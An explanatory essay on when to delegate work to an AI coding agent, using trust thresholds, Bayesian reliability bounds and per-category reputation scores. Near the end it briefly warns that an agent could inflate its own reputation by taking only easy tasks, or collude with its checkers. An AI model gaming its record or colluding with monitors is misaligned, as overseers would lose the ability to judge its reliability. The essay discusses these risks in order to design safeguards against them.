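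## What does a badly chosen class do to a decision to trust?

An engineer who sees only that an agent succeeded at 182 of 200 tasks may give it a migration that they would have done themselves if they had seen its results on migrations alone. The harm from this mistake depends on how much the team gains when the agent succeeds and loses when it fails.

### The trust threshold

Suppose that, compared with having an engineer do a task, delegating it gains *G* if the agent succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average gain is

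pG − (1 − p)L

Delegating is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means that *p* must be greater than

L / (G + L)

This is the trust threshold. If a success saves one hour and a failure takes four hours to fix, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If a failure takes 99 hours to fix, the threshold is 99%. The invented record gives these results for a gain of one hour and a loss of four.

| Tasks counted | Estimated chance of success | Expected gain per task | Decision |
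|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 91% | +0.5 hours | Delegate |
| Migrations | 69% | −0.5 hours | Don't delegate |
| Migrations without tests | 50% | −1.5 hours | Don't delegate |

If the true chance of success is 50%, a manager who relies on the whole record expects to save half an hour per migration but loses an hour and a half on average. A manager who counts all 50 migrations also overestimates that chance by 19 points, but the error does no harm because 69% is still below the threshold.

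The same error would matter if a failure wasted only 1.5 hours, because the threshold for delegating would then be 60%. The manager would delegate based on the 69% estimate and lose a quarter of an hour per task on average. That loss is much smaller because the true chance of success, 50%, is closer to the threshold.

For a single task, the width of the range around an estimate doesn't affect the expected gain. A 70% estimate based on ten tasks and one based on ten thousand lead to the same decision. The width matters when similar tasks will follow, because the manager can then learn from the results.

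### Too broad or too narrow

More data doesn't correct for a class that is too broad. If the agent does another 1,800 tasks in the same mix with the same success rate, the 95% range for the whole record shrinks from 86–94% to about 90–92%. A manager who applies the narrower range to migrations that have no tests is as wrong as before but has more reason to feel sure.

Even failures at these tasks hardly change the overall estimate. Suppose the manager starts delegating migrations without tests and half of them fail. If the agent did nothing else, the estimate would fall below 80% only after 72 of these migrations, and the team would have lost about 108 hours by then. If bug fixes kept arriving at the usual rate, the estimate would never fall that far.

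A class that is too narrow leaves out successes that are relevant evidence. Suppose a cautious manager treats every combination of project and programming language as a separate class, and supervises the agent in each one until the rule of succession gives an 80% chance of success, which takes three successes in a row. If the 150 bug fixes fall into 50 classes of three, the manager supervises all of them. Delegating them would have saved 147 hours and lost 12, so the manager misses out on a net saving of 135 hours if supervising takes as long as doing the work by hand. One failure among the first three tasks in a class would also mean supervising at least five more.

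At this threshold, a needless refusal wastes at most one hour and a failed delegation wastes four, but needless refusals can affect far more tasks. They can also persist, because if engineers do the tasks in a narrow class themselves, the agent never produces the results that would change the estimate. Supervised runs would produce those results. A class that is too broad is harder to notice, because people check unsupervised work less closely.

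### Failures too rare to have happened yet

Some failures are much worse than others, though the examples so far have treated them all as equal. A migration that stops with an error message might waste four hours, while one that destroys a customer's data might do as much harm as wasting 10,000 hours. If trusting the agent saves one hour per task, the chance of destroying data would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 to justify that trust.

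Suppose an agent has completed 300 tasks without a severe failure. If each task had a chance *q* of one, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. To find the largest *q* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Because ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, *q* is about −ln(0.05)/300. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, *n* clean results give an upper 95% limit of about 3/*n*, a "rule of three" that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tasks.

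*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. For a migration, looking thoroughly means comparing the database before and after.

The choice of class greatly affects these limits. Suppose none of the 200 tasks in the invented record destroyed any data. The limit is 1.5% for all 200 tasks, about 6% for the 50 migrations, and 31% for the eight migrations without tests (from the exact equation, since eight is too few for the rule of three). If the bug fixes never touched stored data, they couldn't have destroyed any, so their 150 clean results are irrelevant and the 1.5% limit is meaningless.

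Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little testing can establish when the requirements are very strict. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts out knowing nothing about it. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

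t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, this is one half, just as an agent with 50 straight successes has about an even chance of succeeding at all of the next 50 tasks. Engineers would therefore need to test for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of a billion hours without failure. They could test for less time only if they already had strong grounds for confidence. In one of the paper's examples, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

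Experience with similar products may be a reason to trust a new one. Littlewood and Strigini identify two sources of error in this argument. There may be too few earlier products to learn from, and the new product may not belong to the same population as the old ones. Engineers would need a convincing measure of how similar two products are to deal with the second problem, and they say that none exists. They also say that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

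In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier message and thought it still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now about whether the test set-up and its checks could be trusted. A team that ran 30,000 migrations on copies of databases would have the same doubt about its own set-up and checks.

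### Carrying a clean record into new conditions

Safety assessors often have some grounds for confidence, but not enough to justify a complete starting curve. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, a method for this situation. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. They then consider every starting curve consistent with those beliefs and use the one that gives the worst answer.

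Suppose a manager is 80% sure that an agent destroys data in at most 1 in 1,000 migrations, and wants to claim that it does so in at most 1 in 100. The worst starting curve puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 100. An agent that was much worse than that would soon reveal itself, while one that is only slightly too dangerous can look safe for a long time. After *n* clean migrations, the manager's confidence in the claim should be at least

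0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This is 86% after 50 clean migrations and reaches 95% after 173. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, requires about 300.

A record from different conditions is harder to use. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use were identical to the new ones. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too strict, because a small change usually makes old evidence slightly less relevant, not worthless. They ask assessors to state their confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and include that confidence in the calculation.

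*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to a self-driving car that has driven through one winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84% without any winter driving and 90% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios replace about 120 summer scenarios, so each is worth about an eighth of one. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't show whether summer is worse.

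A long clean record can even count against a system under this method. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, a company wants 95% confidence that its car causes at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles in a new city. Without evidence from elsewhere, it needs 75.5 million clean miles there. If the assessor is 95% sure that the new city is no worse than the old one, 460 million clean miles in the old city reduce this requirement to about 17 million under one of the paper's formulas. But 100 billion clean miles in the old city raise it to about a billion under the same formula.

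This happens because the assessor left a 5% chance that the new city is worse, without saying how much worse. The longer the clean record, the more likely it is that the car is almost perfect in the old city. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect in one city and dangerous in the other, so the worst starting curve puts the whole 5% on that possibility. The assessor can avoid the problem by adding a belief that such a car is unlikely, but only if there is evidence for that belief.

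Reusing an old curve can also be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues warn against starting the assessment of a new system from the old one's curve. For example, suppose an agent's old version was equally likely to fail at half of all tasks or at none. If we assume the same about the new version and it completes five tasks without failing, its expected failure rate is 1.5%. But suppose the developer's improvements would reduce a 50% failure rate to 10%. The new version is then no worse than the old one in either case, yet its expected failure rate after five clean tasks is 3.7%. A version that fails 10% of the time often completes five tasks without failing, so five clean tasks are weaker evidence that the new version never fails.

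These methods are conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that the worst starting curve for one claim may not be the worst for another. They also cite findings that small departures from independence between results can have a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) says independence is a reasonable assumption if uses are rare and the software effectively resets between them, but an agent that remembers earlier tasks does not reset.

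### A separate score for each kind of task

Some developers give an agent more freedom as its record improves. A common way to score that record is the mean of a Beta distribution, as in the rule of succession. *MiniRep* (2026) cites a 2002 reputation system by Jøsang and Ismail as an example. Recent schemes for agents keep a separate score for each category of task, so that success at fixing bugs doesn't raise the score for migrations.

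In *Earned Autonomy*, the game developer Ken Schachter describes a system he built to decide when an agent may act without asking. Each category of action starts at Beta(1, 1). He adds one to the first number when he approves a proposed action and two to the second when he rejects one. The agent may act without asking once its score in that category reaches 0.85 and its uncertainty, defined as 2 divided by the sum of the two numbers, is at most 0.15. A new category meets both conditions after twelve approvals in a row. His early versions used one score per agent, and agents he trusted with routine tasks went on to take new and risky actions without asking.

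A rejection counts twice, so the score is lower than the share of actions he approves. An agent needs about 92% approval to reach 0.85. Counting failures double and also raising the threshold because failures are harmful adjusts for the same harm twice.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a scheme for marketplaces where agents compete for software work. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, and another has completed 30 security audits with 85% success, as judged by experts. For a new audit, the scheme ignores the debugging record and favours the agent with the audits. It also gives more weight to results that someone checked carefully. Separating the two records avoids treating debugging as auditing, but ignoring 500 tasks completely is probably too strict, since Hardy and colleagues found that some general ability carries over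 between benchmarks.

Separate scores don't help if one category contains both trivial and dangerous tasks. Suppose 95% of "database work" tasks are trivial, and the agent succeeds at 99% of them. The other 5% change live customer data, and it succeeds at half of those. Its overall success rate is about 97%, well above the 80% threshold. But if each failed change to live data loses 100 hours, and the other gains and losses stay as before, delegating the whole category loses about 1.6 hours per task on average.

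Schachter tries to prevent this with a second check that multiplies three numbers: how much is at stake, one minus the score, and the uncertainty. The agent must ask for approval when the product is too high. But the last two numbers shrink as approvals accumulate. After 100 approvals of trivial actions, even an action with the highest possible stakes of 1.0 gives about 0.0002, less than the 0.0004 for a routine support ticket that his agent handles without asking. A fixed limit on the possible loss would be safer, because no number of easy successes could override it.

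Someone who would benefit from an agent's freedom, such as a vendor who charges for unsupervised work or an engineer tired of approving actions, can exploit a mixed category by adding easy successes to it. The rule of succession gives 50% for the invented record's migrations without tests. Adding 15 trivial successes, such as renaming empty tables in a practice database, raises this estimate to 80%. Raising the estimate for all migrations to 80% takes 28. Recording the steps of one easy job as separate tasks would also inflate the estimate.

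An agent could also inflate its own reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Chishti and colleagues add that agents might collude with the people or systems that check them, and suggest assigning checkers at random. A company could also have someone with no stake in the score define the categories before any results come in, and choose at random which tasks count towards the score.

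A score can also become outdated once the agent is trusted to act alone, because people stop reviewing each action. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a scheme with four levels of trust for each skill. At the third level, the agent acts alone but a person checks a sample of its work, which provides new results. Sensitive actions, such as large refunds, need approval whatever the agent's record elsewhere. The paper does not otherwise specify how results should move a skill between levels.

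### Deciding without knowing the right class

One response is to act on the worst plausible class. Salako and Muhammad compare conservative inference to a maximin rule, which accepts a system only if the worst estimate consistent with the evidence is good enough. For the migration in the unfamiliar project, the manager would use 50% instead of 69%. This approach makes sense when a failure would be severe and hard to reverse.

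The worst-class rule is too cautious if any class counts as plausible. Each of the three failed bug fixes belongs to some class that contains only that failure, for which the rule of succession gives a 1/3 chance of success. A manager who accepted such classes could reject almost any task, so a class should count only if there is a reason to think it matters, such as the agent's inability to check its work without tests. The worst-class rule is also too cautious when the worst class is improbable and failures do little harm. If the manager is 90% sure that the agent succeeds 95% of the time and 10% sure that it succeeds half the time, its average chance of success is 90.5%. Delegating would save about half an hour per task, but the rule forbids it.

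Averaging over the classes avoids this problem. The mixture model gave about 60% for the migration, below the 80% threshold. If the manager believes the weights, averaging maximises the expected gain for a single task. But it is too cautious if many similar tasks will follow, because it ignores what the manager could learn from trying a few.

Suppose a manager thinks an agent's success rate on a new kind of migration is equally likely to be 95% or 50%. The average is 72.5%, which is too low to delegate the next migration unsupervised. But the manager expects 40 of these migrations and could supervise the first five. They should delegate the remaining 35 only if the agent succeeds at all five, which would make the 95% rate about 96% likely.

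An agent with the 95% rate passes this trial 77% of the time and then saves 0.75 hours per task. One with the 50% rate passes 3% of the time and then loses 1.5 hours per task. The trial is therefore worth

35 × (½ × 0.77 × 0.75 − ½ × 0.03 × 1.5)

or about 9 hours. If supervising a migration takes half an hour longer than doing it by hand, five trials cost 2.5 hours, so they pay for themselves as long as at least ten more migrations will follow. This is what decision theorists mean by the value of information. It depends on whether a result could change the decision and on how many later tasks would benefit. Schachter also calls his product of three numbers the value of information, but it takes no account of either.

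Supervised trials are unnecessary for ordinary bug fixes, because the agent already has 150 relevant results. Requiring a new trial for every project, however similar, is also too cautious. And trials can't rule out rare severe failures, since after five clean trials the upper limit on the chance of one is still 45%.

When failures would be severe, a team can expand the agent's work in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. Assessors calculate a conservative lower limit on the chance that a self-driving car will operate for a limited period without failure, and use it to decide how far to deploy the car. Safe operation then supports a longer or wider deployment. With the less cautious flat curve, an agent that has completed 300 tasks without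 a severe failure has a 95% chance of completing the next 15 without one. The team could let it do those 15 and then recalculate. This would be too slow for harmless work, where waiting is worse than an occasional failure.

A team can also limit delegation to stated contexts. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a written "operational envelope" that specifies what an agent may do, in which areas and under what conditions. Agents with more autonomy are tested on more scenarios and must reach a higher pass mark. *CUBICS* (2026) applies a related idea to self-driving systems, estimating the chance of failure separately for each situation.

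*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for such limits. It proves that being willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent requires complete trust in its expectations and near-perfect agreement with its values. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In the paper's example, an agent that is underconfident about the weather gives rain a 60% chance when rain is certain and a 40% chance when there will be none. Someone who starts at 50% does at least as well by letting the agent decide whether to take a simple bet on rain, whatever the price, as by deciding themselves. Yet if they knew the agent had said 60%, they would accept some bets that it would refuse.

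Limits can also reduce the time lost to a failure. If the agent works on a copy and an engineer can restore the original, a failed migration might waste half an hour instead of four hours. The trust threshold then falls from 80% to 0.5/1.5, or 33%, and even the 50% estimate is high enough, so the managers would no longer need to agree on a class. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter control of irreversible actions than of reversible ones. For high-stakes work, they suggest giving an agent access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

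Stated contexts are too cautious if people write them so narrowly that most useful work falls outside them, or never widen them as good results come in. Someone also has to recognise when a task is outside them, which is difficult if nobody records the relevant feature, such as whether a project is new to the agent. Requiring approval for too many actions can even make dangerous ones more likely to get through. Schachter warns that people who have to approve everything soon start approving without looking.
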